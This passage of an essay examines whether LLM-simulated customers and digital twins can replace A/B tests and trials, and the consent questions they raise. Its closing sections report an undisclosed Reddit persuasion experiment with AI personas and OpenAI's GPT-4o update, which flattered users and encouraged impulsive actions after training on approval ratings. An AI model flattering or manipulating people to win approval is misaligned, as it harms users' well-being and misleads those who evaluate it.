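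This was also close to the easiest possible case. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plain-language account of the research, points out that the outcome was a simple click, the interventions were short texts of the same kind, and thousands of past tests were available for the correction. Leakage doesn't seem to explain the result, since the model could not complete the headlines from their first four words.

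### Amazon's marketing tests

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past tests at Amazon of changes to marketing content, such as its text, images or layout. For each test they used 1,000 simulated customers, each built from the profile of a real customer in that test, and had every simulated customer respond to both versions.

The simulation agreed with the real tests on the direction of the effect 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Hut and Masoero also sorted each result into one of three decisions: launch the change, treat it as harmful, or call it inconclusive. The simulated and real decisions agreed 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The standard error was 6 percentage points, so the simulation may have been no better than guessing at the decision the company has to make.

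The main problem was the size of the predicted effects. The average error was several times as large as the median real effect, because the simulated customers reacted to changes much more strongly than real ones did.

Hut and Masoero then calibrated the simulation on 16 of the tests. They simulated customers in the period before each test, for which Amazon knew how often each one had clicked, and learned a correction that brought the simulated clicks into line with the real ones. They applied this correction to the simulated test. The squared error fell by a factor of about 77, so the typical error shrank roughly ninefold.

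This method is appealing because it uses no human outcomes from the test itself. But customers saw only the old version in the earlier period, so the correction could capture how often people click but not how they respond to a change. The correction also preserves the order of the predictions, so it can shrink an exaggerated effect but will rarely fix one that points in the wrong direction. When most real effects are tiny, shrinking every estimate toward zero greatly reduces the error even if the simulation cannot predict which version is better. Hut and Masoero do not report how often the calibrated simulation agreed with the real launch decisions, so it is unclear whether it had become useful for making them.

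### Too small at Spotify, too large at Amazon

Simulated effects were less than half the real size in Spotify's study but several times too large in Amazon's, most likely because the models were used for different tasks.

GPT-4o-mini estimated a typical reader's click rate for one headline at a time. Uncertain estimates fall close to the usual rate, so the estimates for different headlines come out too similar. Amazon's simulated shoppers instead had to decide whether to click. A model making that choice in character takes the whole banner into account, while a real shopper may scroll past without reading it.

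Persson and colleagues offer another explanation, random variation in the model's answers. This noise weakens a correction based on those answers, because it makes the predictions look less closely related to behavior than they are. But it averages out when one compares the raw predictions for two sets of headlines, so it can't be why those predictions gave only 39 percent of the effect. On average, GPT-4o-mini must have predicted too small an effect for question headlines.

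Halving every simulated effect, as GPT-4's record on survey experiments might suggest, would therefore have made the Spotify estimate worse.

### Personas that look at web pages

Some systems show simulated customers web pages instead of descriptions. SimAB, from Adobe and ETH Zurich, gives GPT-5 screenshots of two designs and has it choose between them as a range of invented users. *SimAB* (Rieder, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on 47 past A/B tests with a clear winner. The system reached a verdict on 45 and picked the winner in 30 of those, or 67 percent.

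Rieder and colleagues compare this with the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. A better comparison is a rule that always picks the new design, which would have scored 62 percent because the new design won 28 of the 45 tests. In the 17 tests that the old design won, SimAB picked it only 8 times.

SimAB did better when the simulated users agreed quickly. About 60 percent of the tests needed no more than 70 simulated users to reach a verdict, and SimAB was right on 75 percent of those. But every test in the collection had a real winner, so the study can't show how often SimAB would declare one when the designs perform equally well, as many do in ordinary use.

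In *AGENT A/B*, Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 simulated shoppers browse the live Amazon website. Half saw the usual list of product filters and half saw a shorter one. The shoppers with the shorter list made 414 purchases and the others made 403, a difference in the same direction as in a parallel experiment on two million people. Lu and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but with 500 shoppers in each group, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. A random guess would also match the direction of a single test half the time.

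The simulated shoppers behaved quite differently from people. Real customers searched 6.4 times and made 0.62 purchases per session, while the simulated ones searched 1.4 times and made 0.81 purchases. Lu and colleagues present the system as an addition to tests on people, and these results support that.

### Is simulation least reliable where it would help most?

The Spotify team's main argument against replacing A/B tests is that the promise of simulation is "least justified precisely when it offers the most benefit," which is when a change is novel. A company can check surrogacy and comparability on past changes, because it knows how people responded to them. A failed check shows that an assumption is false, but a passed check gives little evidence about a change unlike any the company has tried, such as a new pricing model. Those are the changes for which a company most wants a forecast.

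The logic is sound, but the team's demonstration of it is weak. In a simulation with known answers, their method's estimate was off by 0.14 for a new kind of treatment, whose true effect was 0.72, but it was also off by 0.12 for a familiar treatment, whose true effect was only 0.30.

The PIE study provides better evidence because it measured how much accuracy drops on unfamiliar cases. PIE also applies results from past experiments to new cases, though it does not simulate customers. It explained 87 percent of the variation for new campaigns by advertisers in its training data and 72 percent for advertisers it had never seen. When the training data contained no travel companies, its accuracy on travel campaigns dropped by 25 percentage points. Predicting across campaign years lowered its accuracy by 21 points. But a model trained only on ads aimed at people who already knew the company lost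 less than one point on ads aimed at people who did not.

Some kinds of novelty are therefore harmless, but it isn't obvious in advance which ones. A company can find out by withholding a whole category of past tests from training and checking the model's predictions for that category. This partly answers the Spotify team's worry about new ideas, because it measures how much accuracy the model loses on an unfamiliar category. It does not work for an idea that belongs to no existing category.

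The claim that simulation would help most with new ideas is more doubtful. The practitioners whom Rieder and colleagues interviewed wanted it for pages with too few visitors to test and for small changes that weren't worth a full test. These changes are mostly familiar, so a company may have plenty of past tests of similar ones. But their effects are small, and SimAB was least accurate where the simulated users took longest to agree. Simulation is most trustworthy for familiar kinds of change with large effects, and a company with a long history of testing has probably already made most of those.

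More human data extends the range of changes that count as familiar. Persson and colleagues think surrogacy is most plausible when a company trains the model on its own past experiments, including which version each user saw. That could take many experiments. PIE explained only 37 percent of the variation when it learned from 50 experiments, 72 percent with 400, and 81 percent with 1,600. Companies also have to keep running experiments, because a correction fits one version of a language model and providers regularly replace their models.

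### Screening needs only a ranking

Defenders of simulation can reply that much of this doesn't matter if companies use simulation only to choose which ideas to test. A company that can test 35 of its 100 ideas needs to know which 35 are most promising, but not how large their effects are.

A rough calculation suggests that simulations can help choose which ideas to A/B test. About 12 percent of Spotify's A/B tests end with the company shipping an improvement, according to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*. Suppose that 12 of 100 ideas are good, and that a simulation correctly judges 70 percent of the good ideas and 70 percent of the bad ones. It would pass about 8 good ideas and 26 bad ones. Testing those 34 ideas would find about 8 improvements, compared with about 4 from testing 34 ideas chosen at random.

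The gain is smaller if most of the other 88 ideas have no effect, because the simulation's predictions for them would be no better than chance. It would pass about 44 of them along with the 8 good ones, and testing those 52 ideas would find 8 improvements, compared with about 6 from testing 52 ideas picked at random. Either way, the screen throws out 4 of the 12 good ideas, so it is worth using only if the company has many more ideas than it can test.

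A useful ranking also requires the errors to be similar for all the candidates. A simulation that exaggerates every effect threefold still ranks them correctly, but one that exaggerates the appeal of discounts and underrates the appeal of simpler pages will rank discounts too high. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake for the Swedish vaccination trial, where it rated a message that had almost no effect higher than a payment that worked.

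Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, asked simulated clients about two revisions of a business contract. When the prompts described the clients in detail, the more extensive revision was 17 percentage points more acceptable than the other, and models from three companies agreed on the order. Without the descriptions, it was 15.5 points less acceptable. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the descriptions may not fully explain the reversal. Still, a company that describes its customers wrongly could end up testing the wrong revision.

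A company that tests only the ideas that pass screening also never finds out which rejected ideas would have worked. Hut and Masoero warn that this could most affect customers whom the model represents badly, such as people who rarely use the service. Ideas that would help them might never reach a live test. A company could guard against this by testing a few randomly chosen rejected ideas and counting how many succeed.

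Even a good ranking covers only the outcome that the simulation predicts. Spotify's teams roll back about 42 percent of launched experiments to prevent harms outside the main target, such as more crashes or shorter sessions. No offline evaluation had detected those problems.

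## Whose consent is needed when nobody is enrolled

Nobody enrolled in Amazon's simulated marketing tests, although each simulated customer was based on a real customer's profile. The argument for running such simulations without asking anyone is that researchers need consent only for what they do to people, and a simulation does nothing to anybody.

That works if exposure to an intervention is the only thing a person might want to refuse. There are at least three others.

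| What a person might refuse | Example | What simulation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to an intervention | Taking a trial drug | Nobody faces it until someone acts on the result |
| Reuse of their data | Old trial records train a model | Nothing, because the model needs the records |
| A model of them as an individual | A digital twin forecasts one patient's memory loss | Simulation creates the issue |
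| A model that speaks for their group | A language model answers as a blind person | Simulation creates the issue |

### Data collected for something else

Unlearn trained its Alzheimer's model on the records of 6,736 people who had joined earlier studies. Other models are trained on the records of people who only went to a doctor or bought something. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) describes a project in which Britain's National Health Service gave the AI company DeepMind identifiable patient records without explicit consent or an ethics board's approval. Both organizations claimed that the patients' consent was implied.

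In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that the federal government conducts, supports or regulates. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual from whom a researcher gets information through intervention or interaction, or about whom the researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information. The rule doesn't cover research on information that identifies nobody, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*. So a scientist who receives 10,000 hospital records without names can usually train a model on them without asking the patients. The rule also doesn't cover the dead, including many past Alzheimer's patients, although medical privacy law still protects their records.

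US researchers can also ask people in one study for broad consent, which is permission for later studies that nobody has planned yet. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that a 2017 revision added this option. Consent forms must also tell people whether researchers may reuse their samples without asking again, after removing the identifying details.

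Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also exempts some data but sets a different cutoff. It exempts fully anonymous data but covers pseudonymized data, where someone holds a key that links the records to names. It relaxes some restrictions for scientific research that takes "suitable and specific measures" to protect people. WHO points out that the regulation doesn't list those measures or distinguish academic from commercial research.

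Both systems therefore depend on whether anyone can work out who a record belongs to, which can change over time. With an ethics board's approval, a researcher in New Zealand removed the identifying details from a set of chest X-rays and shared it worldwide. A later project showed that X-rays of the same person could be linked, so anyone with a named X-ray of a patient might find that patient in the set. The hosting platforms then received a request to take the set down.

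Anonymity also doesn't protect a patient who objects to how her data are used. She may have given them for cancer research and not want them to help a company sell insurance. Once the data are anonymous, she can't find out how anyone uses them or take them back. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, which covers health databases, requires only that she be told this beforehand.

The best reply is that adding her record to a training set burdens her very little, while locking data away harms other patients. Using her record doesn't affect her body and barely changes the model. Asking everybody is often impossible, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't, as happened in the Facebook vaccination survey. An opt-in rule could make a model less accurate for the patients who didn't reply. BioMarin also used the records of 42 untreated children to test cerliponase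 alfa without withholding it from anyone. Otherwise, the company would have needed a control arm of children who were losing the ability to walk.

The international guidelines of CIOMS, a body that advises on research ethics, offer a reasonable compromise. An ethics board may waive consent for the reuse of stored data if the study would be impracticable without the waiver, has important social value, and poses no more than minimal risk. A model that reduces the placebo arm of an Alzheimer's trial probably meets these conditions, while one that tests which banner sells more shoes would lack the social value, though it would probably never be held to them.

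Researchers can still tell people about the studies that use their data when consent is waived. WHO suggests doing so regularly, "but not too often", and letting people opt out of one study or all of them. Opting out takes effort, so a database that includes people by default should lose fewer of them than one that asks permission first. Institutions can also restrict access to records while still allowing research on them. The US National Institutes of Health, or NIH (2025), proposed common rules in December 2025 for which participants' data should be under controlled access.

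### Records that belong to nobody

Some universities go further and treat generated patient records as outside human research. Since 2018, Washington University in St. Louis has let its medical researchers download artificial records modelled on patients across a hospital network. The university does not class the use of these records as research on human subjects because they contain no protected health information. Researchers need an ethics board's approval to download the original data.

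Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University informatics researchers describe value of synthetic data* reports that the researchers see a major advantage in not having to go back to the ethics board for each new study. In September 2025, *Nature* covered the practice in a story that WashU Medicine lists under the headline "AI-generated medical data can sidestep usual ethics review, universities say".

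The universities have a good argument against having an ethics board review each study that uses synthetic records. If the records reveal nothing about any real person, the review protects nobody. But the generator was built from real patients' data, and whether its output reveals anything about those patients depends on how closely it copies their data.

Suppose only one patient at a hospital is 91, has had a heart transplant and has a certain rare muscle disease. A synthetic data generator that reproduces this combination may produce a record that also lists her depression. A neighbour who knows the first three facts could then learn about the depression. To prevent this, the generator has to blur or break up such combinations, so a researcher studying transplants in people with that muscle disease will be looking at patterns the software invented.

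WHO calls these inventions intersectional hallucinations and describes a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. A university therefore can't promise that its generated records are both perfectly private and as good as the originals for every question. The generated records may still be good enough for questions about common conditions, where no single patient's data affects the answer much.

European law is less settled than the American universities' practice suggests. The GDPR applies when the generator is trained, because training uses personal data. It was so unclear whether the output is still personal data that Britain's medicines regulator commissioned a 2023 report on the question, according to the PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research*. Jiang, Domingues and Mendes, in *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*, describe generated data as a promising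 way to share medical images that the GDPR makes hard to share.

Even some enthusiasts want rules. The University of Cambridge reports that four of its researchers, writing in *The Lancet Digital Health*, urged policymakers to act on the governance of such data. One of them, Mihaela van der Schaar, is also the first author of the manifesto that promoted digital twins in drug trials.

It would be sensible for the review board to examine the generator once, carefully, before anyone uses it. The board would check what the patients had agreed to and how hard it is to recover a real record. Later studies could then skip a full review unless they combined the generated records with other data.

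### A forecast about one person

A digital twin, unlike a generated record, is about a particular person, and its forecast may tell a trial participant something she doesn't know.

The Common Rule's definition of a human subject includes people about whom researchers generate identifiable private information. The drafters may have been thinking of laboratory results, but the words seem to apply equally well to a forecast that a named woman will be unable to live alone in two years. On that reading, a researcher who builds a digital twin from her existing records is doing research on her even if they never meet.

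The participant may also not want to know her forecast. The Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine gives everyone the right to information collected about their health, and requires researchers and doctors to respect a wish not to be told. A consent form should therefore explain who will see the forecast, whether the participant can see it, and whether her doctor will act on it. The argument that consent is impracticable is strong for thousands of old records but weak in a trial, where asking adds almost no burden because she is already signing a form.

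Withdrawal is a harder problem. Suppose a woman joins an Alzheimer's trial, and a model predicts from her first memory tests and brain scan that her score will fall six points over 18 months on placebo. After three months she leaves the trial and asks the researchers to delete everything they have about her.

Someone who withdraws from a study has no simple right to have her data erased. Under the Council of Europe's 2019 recommendation on health data, researchers should destroy or anonymize her data without compromising the study's validity, and should tell her what they have done. The GDPR lets researchers refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research. In drug trials, the FDA expects companies to keep all the data they collected before a participant left. Otherwise a drug that made people ill enough to quit would look safer than it is, because the results would leave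 out the people it harmed.

The twin complicates this because it can keep forecasting her results after she drops out. Statisticians normally have to account for everyone who was randomized, and the forecast is an obvious way to fill in her missing last 15 months. But a speaker at an MRCT Center webinar in May 2026 said that people who drop out tend to be sicker and less engaged than those who stay, so they may also be the hardest to model.

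When a participant withdraws from a trial, researchers should be able to keep the forecast they made before she left and use it as a prognostic score. They computed it from data she agreed to give, so it is much like her recorded age, and removing it would damage a trial that other people are still taking risks for. Using her digital twin to fill in her missing results is different, because the researchers would be following a model of her after she stopped them from following her. They should do this only if the consent form said they might, and they should report how much the trial's result depends on it, because a forecast of her health on placebo doesn't account for why she left.

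If a participant withdraws, developers shouldn't use her data to train their next model. Removing her data from an existing model is much harder because her record isn't stored in any one part of it, and the usual way to be sure it's gone is to retrain the model without it. To be honest with participants, developers should tell them in advance the date after which their data will stay in the model permanently.

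### The customer behind the simulated shopper

Suppose a man has shopped at an online store for ten years. The store gives a language model his profile and asks how he would respond to a new banner. Nobody shows him the banner, and no employee reads the profile.

A shopper has still lost something if his profile reveals more than he meant to tell. If he buys glucose test strips, the simulated shopper built from his purchases behaves like someone with diabetes, although he never told the store about his health. WHO says that ordinary personal data can become health data once somebody analyses them for health purposes.

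Removing his name wouldn't make the profile anonymous. In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people and found that the place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90 percent of them. A ten-year shopping record will almost certainly be unique.

The Common Rule, the American regulation on human research, doesn't normally protect a customer when a store studies him with its own money. The GDPR does cover him. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, including to predict their preferences or behaviour. The store doesn't need his consent if it can show a legitimate interest that outweighs his, but he can object. If he objects to the use of his data for direct marketing, the store has to stop. For other purposes, it can continue if it shows compelling grounds. It is debatable which rule applies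 when the store tests a banner on a simulated version of him and then shows it to everyone.

The store's best defence is that the simulation hardly affects him, because the store wants to know the average response of its customers and he is one of a thousand.

But that defence also weakens the case for using his profile. If only the average matters, the store could instead invent a thousand customers with a realistic mix of ages, incomes and habits. Individual profiles might make the estimate more accurate, but detailed personal answers added little to the twins that Peng, Gui and Brucks built. The GDPR requires companies to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose, so the store should first check whether invented customers work as well.

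### Speaking for a group

A model that answers as an invented customer, such as "a blind woman", doesn't use any particular blind woman's data, but anyone who acts on its answers treats them as the views of blind women.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested how good such answers are. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four language models, including GPT-4, answered each question 100 times in the role of each group. The researchers compared the free-text answers using six measures of similarity.

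One study tested whether four models sounded more like members of a group or more like outsiders imitating them. It used six measures, which gave 24 comparisons per identity on the question of what life is like for such a person in America, and 48 across the two political questions asked about each identity.

| Identity | Model significantly closer to outsiders, on daily life | Model significantly closer to outsiders, on politics |
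|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The six measures describe the same answers, so the comparisons overlap and 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border, which is what a sighted person might imagine a blind person would think about.

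Wang and colleagues trace this to the training data. People rarely state their identity online, and an outsider may well have written the text that mentions a group. The model therefore learns what people write about blind people more easily than what blind people write. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rewrite it more positively, because the assigned identity made little difference to the answers on those tasks.

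The models also made each group look too uniform. On nearly every measure, their 100 answers varied less than those of 100 real people. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually covered only three of the five possible ratings. When asked about being non-binary, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant explained that he used both "he" and "they".

Two remedies helped a little. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought its answers closer to what Black participants wrote, but not all the way. Raising the randomness of the model's output made its answers more varied, but GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's. For researchers who only want a wide range of reactions to a product, identities were unnecessary, because random descriptions of people's hobbies and pets usually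 produced at least as wide a range.

The experiments date from the summer of 2023, so the exact counts may not hold for current models. But exaggerated uniformity is probably also one reason for the false alarms from GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on social science studies. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to persist while models learn mainly by predicting web text, and make no claim about models trained on answers linked to the people who gave them. Chiron, which was trained on 63 social science studies, is closer to the second kind of model.

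Simulating a group may not be a matter of consent at all. No blind person can give permission on behalf of all blind people, and researchers already use surveys of 1,000 people to draw conclusions about millions who never agreed to it. But members of the group answer a survey themselves, and they can give answers the researchers didn't expect. A transport agency that tests a ticket app on simulated blind passengers may build excellent speech output and never discover that many visually impaired people have some sight and want larger text.

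The group being simulated needs a part in the work. The agency could use simulated passengers to improve a draft questionnaire, then give it to real passengers. Wang and colleagues likewise accept models as a supplement to people, and see a case for using them when the material would distress human participants. They paid their participants $12 an hour, so cost is rarely a good reason to ask nobody.

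### The people treated afterwards

Testing on simulated data only postpones people's exposure to the intervention. A drug company that replaces a control arm of 200 people with digital twins spares those 200 the placebo, but if the twins' predictions were wrong, the consequences fall on everyone who later takes the drug. Daniele Bertolini of Unlearn told the MRCT Center webinar that the consequences of a wrong decision are always serious when twins serve as the control group.

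Future patients have no say in the simulation, and the ethics board can do little for them. The Common Rule tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results among its risks. This makes sense for a randomized trial, which gives a regulator good evidence to judge later. But when the evidence is a simulation, the study endangers nobody, so the board has no safety risks left to weigh.

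These patients get one chance to consent, when a doctor offers them the drug. For that consent to mean much, they need to know that the drug's apparent benefit comes from a comparison with a model. Drug labels should state this plainly. Trial participants should hear it too, because some will have joined partly to help find out whether the drug works.

### What ethics boards should check

Guidance for ethics boards now covers much of this. WHO suggests that boards could require researchers to explain how risky the project is and to hand over their assessments of the data. Its advice on data and on AI tools comes down to a handful of checks:

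1. How did somebody collect the original data, and did the people in it know?
2. Which groups are missing or badly represented, and what have the researchers done about it?
3. Could anyone identify a person by combining the data with another source?
4. If the data are generated, what real data did the generator learn from, and what associations might it have invented?
5. What evidence shows that the model works for this particular use, and where does it fail?

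The MRCT Center's framework for boards that review trials involving AI adds human oversight and informed consent. If a trial uses digital twins, the board should also ask what will happen to a participant's twin if the participant leaves.

Ethics boards probably cannot do all this. They already struggle with their workload, and the experts who advised WHO concluded that a wider mandate might overwhelm them. Those experts would give more of the work to others, such as the committees that decide who may use a database. This suits old records and generated ones, where the main decisions concern the data. Digital twins of trial participants should stay with the ethics board, which has to read the consent form anyway.

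Tests on simulated shoppers will probably get no outside review. Companies can class such work as product development, and WHO warns that even health research may avoid review this way.

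## Whether simulation spares users from being tested on

Advocates of simulated customers say that real customers benefit too, because fewer of them see a bad version of a product. They hope to reduce exposure, which here means getting an intervention before anyone has measured its effects on people.

Companies expose people to product changes all the time. A shop that moves its checkout button overnight exposes every visitor the next day. If it moves the button for a random half of its visitors, it exposes half as many people and also learns whether the move helped. Yet we call only the second change an experiment, and many people object to it more, a tendency known as the A/B illusion. A product change becomes an experiment on people when a company varies it to compare the results. Whether the company has wronged anybody also depends on what it did to them and what it told them.

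### Facebook's feed and OkCupid's scores

For a week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on the News Feeds of 689,003 people. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Facebook left some of friends' positive posts out of one group's feeds and some of their negative posts out of another's. Each group had a control group whose feeds left out a similar share of posts at random. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two co-authors published the results in 2014. The table shows how the users' own writing changed, in percentage points of all the words they wrote.

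| What Facebook hid | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | −0.1 | +0.04 |
| Negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

In Facebook's 2014 news feed experiment, the largest change was that users wrote one fewer positive word per thousand, or about one fewer in every 25 posts. No effect exceeded 0.02 standard deviations, and an experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably. Simulated users would have been useless for detecting it, because the language models that researchers tested on social science studies in 2026 had an average error at least 40 times the size of the effect.

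The study also measured word use, and a person who writes slightly fewer cheerful words is not necessarily sadder. The harm to the average user was probably negligible, but a few people may have reacted badly without noticeably changing the average. The only stated condition for selection was viewing Facebook in English, so the experiment presumably included people with depression.

The published paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. According to EPIC, a US privacy group, the policy at the time did not mention research, testing or analysis, and Facebook added those words four months after the experiment. *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014) reported Facebook's reply that its policy covered the study whether or not it used the word "research". Either way, users could not refuse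 to take part because they did not know about the study.

A few weeks after that dispute began, *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) described the dating site OkCupid's own experiments. The site told pairs of people whom its algorithm rated a 30 percent match that they were a 90 percent match. These pairs sent each other more first messages and were more likely to exchange at least four messages. The site also told some good matches that they were bad ones. Afterwards it gave everyone the correct figure. Rudder does not say how many people were involved.

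OkCupid had good reason to ask whether its match score predicted good conversations only because users believed it. Its logs couldn't answer this, because the site had always shown users the score it computed. But it could have found out without showing anyone a false score, by hiding the score from some pairs. If the good matches had still got on better than the bad ones, that would have shown that the algorithm was detecting something real.

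Eighteen months earlier, OkCupid had removed every photo from the site for seven hours to promote a blind-dating app. This affected everyone who logged on, and Rudder could compare the results only with a normal Tuesday. But users could see that the photos were gone. The false scores were worse because they misled users about each other, and they would have done so even if the site had tested only twenty pairs. Simulation reduces the number of people exposed, but it helps with this kind of wrong only if it replaces the deception altogether.

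### What screening spares people

Simulation is most useful for finding obvious faults. If simulated shoppers can't complete a purchase because a form rejects their address, the company can fix the form before real customers use it. Spotify similarly uses language models to grade qualities such as relevance and tone, so teams can drop weak candidates before a live test.

Advocates also hope to use simulation to find out which groups a change would harm. Lu and colleagues suggest simulating older adults and people with poor digital skills, whom companies often leave out of early tests. In their Amazon study, simulated older and male shoppers spent more with the shorter list of filters, while simulated younger shoppers spent less. Lu and colleagues say the pattern matched the direction of the test on people, but their comparison gives human figures only for the old design. Spending is also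 a poor measure of harm, because a shopper who spends more when she can no longer find the filter for cheap products would count as a success.

Screening ideas by simulation doesn't reduce the number of people tested on if the company runs as many live tests as before. In the earlier example of a company with 100 ideas, testing 34 at random would show customers about 30 that weren't improvements, and testing the 34 that passed the simulation would still show them about 26.

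A company could instead run fewer tests, but there is reason to doubt it would. Lu and colleagues interviewed six practitioners who run tests on more than a million users each. They described intense competition for user traffic, which forces teams to test changes to the same part of a page one after another. If simulation frees some traffic, another team is probably waiting to use it. Simulation may even increase the number of live tests, because a team can produce and screen many more variants. This is an inference from a few interviews, since nobody seems to have measured whether companies that simulate their users test less on real ones.

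The evidence that simulators depend on live tests is much better. The methods that worked best for Upworthy's headlines and Facebook's ads learned from hundreds of past experiments on people. Automated checks can also miss real improvements. Spotify gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, which showed no gain on the coding company Qodo's automated checks although it had improved substantially on longer tasks. If a company tests some rejected versions to catch such errors, it shows some users versions it expects to be worse in order to spare later users from them.

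### Release without a control group

A company that trusts its simulator might skip the live test and release the winning version to everyone. Suppose it has 10 million subscribers, 5 percent of whom cancel in a normal month, and the new version raises that to 5.2 percent.

An A/B test with 200,000 people in each group would probably detect the increase, since the difference between the groups would be about three times its standard error. About 400 extra people would cancel during the test. If the company instead released the version to everyone, about 20,000 extra people would cancel every month. The company would see cancellations rise slightly, but a competitor's price cut or the end of the holidays could have the same effect, so it might never trace the rise to the new version.

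The company could keep a random 2 percent of subscribers on the old version after the release as a control group, which would make the harm visible. But this would be an A/B test in which nearly everybody gets the untested version, so the simulation would have greatly increased the number of people exposed to it.

The worry about unmeasured harm rests mainly on arithmetic, but the heart drugs encainide and flecainide show that such harm can happen. A company can undo a change to its website much faster than doctors can change their habits, so a mistake need not last as long if the company notices it.

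### Predicting people and steering them

A simulator that predicts how a particular customer would respond to a message can also find the message she is least able to resist. A company could write 500 messages, test them all on a simulation of her, and send her the one predicted to work best. Screening is the same until the last step, when the company averages the predictions over many customers and picks one message for everybody instead of the best one for each person.

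A company can produce manipulative messages without anyone intending to. If a false deadline or an appeal to loneliness sells the most, a search for the best-selling message will find it. The simulation also won't include regret or refund requests unless somebody programmed them in.

Simulations of individuals, such as the digital twins that Peng, Gui and Brucks built, are currently too inaccurate for this to work very well. But a company can profit from being right slightly more often across millions of people, even if it is wrong about some of them. Researchers have already tried a crude version of this on people who had not agreed to it.

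### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without telling the people they were replying to (dates from Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025). The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces a statement by the forum's moderators, who learned of the experiment only afterwards.

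The researchers also used a language model to guess people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. A model then used those guesses to write personalized arguments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt for the guesses falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

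The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers originally planned arguments based on values and switched to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but also said that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers later decided not to publish.

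The researchers had argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators replied that OpenAI had recently studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented.

The moderators are right that the researchers could have worked offline with downloaded posts, but that study could not fully replace the live one. Paid readers can rate how convincing AI-written replies are, but their ratings don't show whether the person who wrote the post would have changed their mind. The researchers could still have recruited volunteers who agreed to argue with a partner that might be AI. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator says the forum is happy to help researchers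 who ask first. The moderators would have turned down this particular study, but expecting a refusal doesn't justify failing to ask.

The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that people who take part in a study provide a service, so researchers must tell them the risks, even when these are low. Her reasoning is also a reply to the university's point about minimal risk.

The draft results provide some evidence for the worry about manipulation. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, the personalized comments did best, succeeding 18 percent of the time, and users did not notice they were talking to an AI (The Decoder). But visitors to this forum have asked for counterarguments, so they may be easier to persuade than most people. The accounts also lied about who they were, which makes it hard to say how much of their success came from personalization.

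A good simulation of each Reddit user would not have made the experiment any more acceptable. The researchers could have tried hundreds of arguments on the simulated user and posted only the strongest. This would have spared the real user the weaker arguments, but still exposed her to the one most likely to persuade her.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

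The update had passed the two kinds of test companies usually rely on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good, and that small A/B tests suggested users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results.

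This complicates the case for live testing, because a randomized experiment on real users also missed the problem. The experiment measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the product, all of which flattery tends to improve. A control group can't reveal a harm that nobody measures, and here users' approval was a surrogate for their well-being, much as suppressing extra heartbeats was a surrogate for survival.

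The update also shows how a company can manipulate people without meaning to. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Training a model to win approval is close to searching for the message that sells the most, and the resulting model encouraged some users in ways that were bad for them.

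Everyone who used ChatGPT that weekend was in effect part of a larger test. OpenAI caught the problem within days because the flattery was obvious and users complained. If the update had slowly made people more dependent on the chatbot, the company might have seen only that they were using it more.

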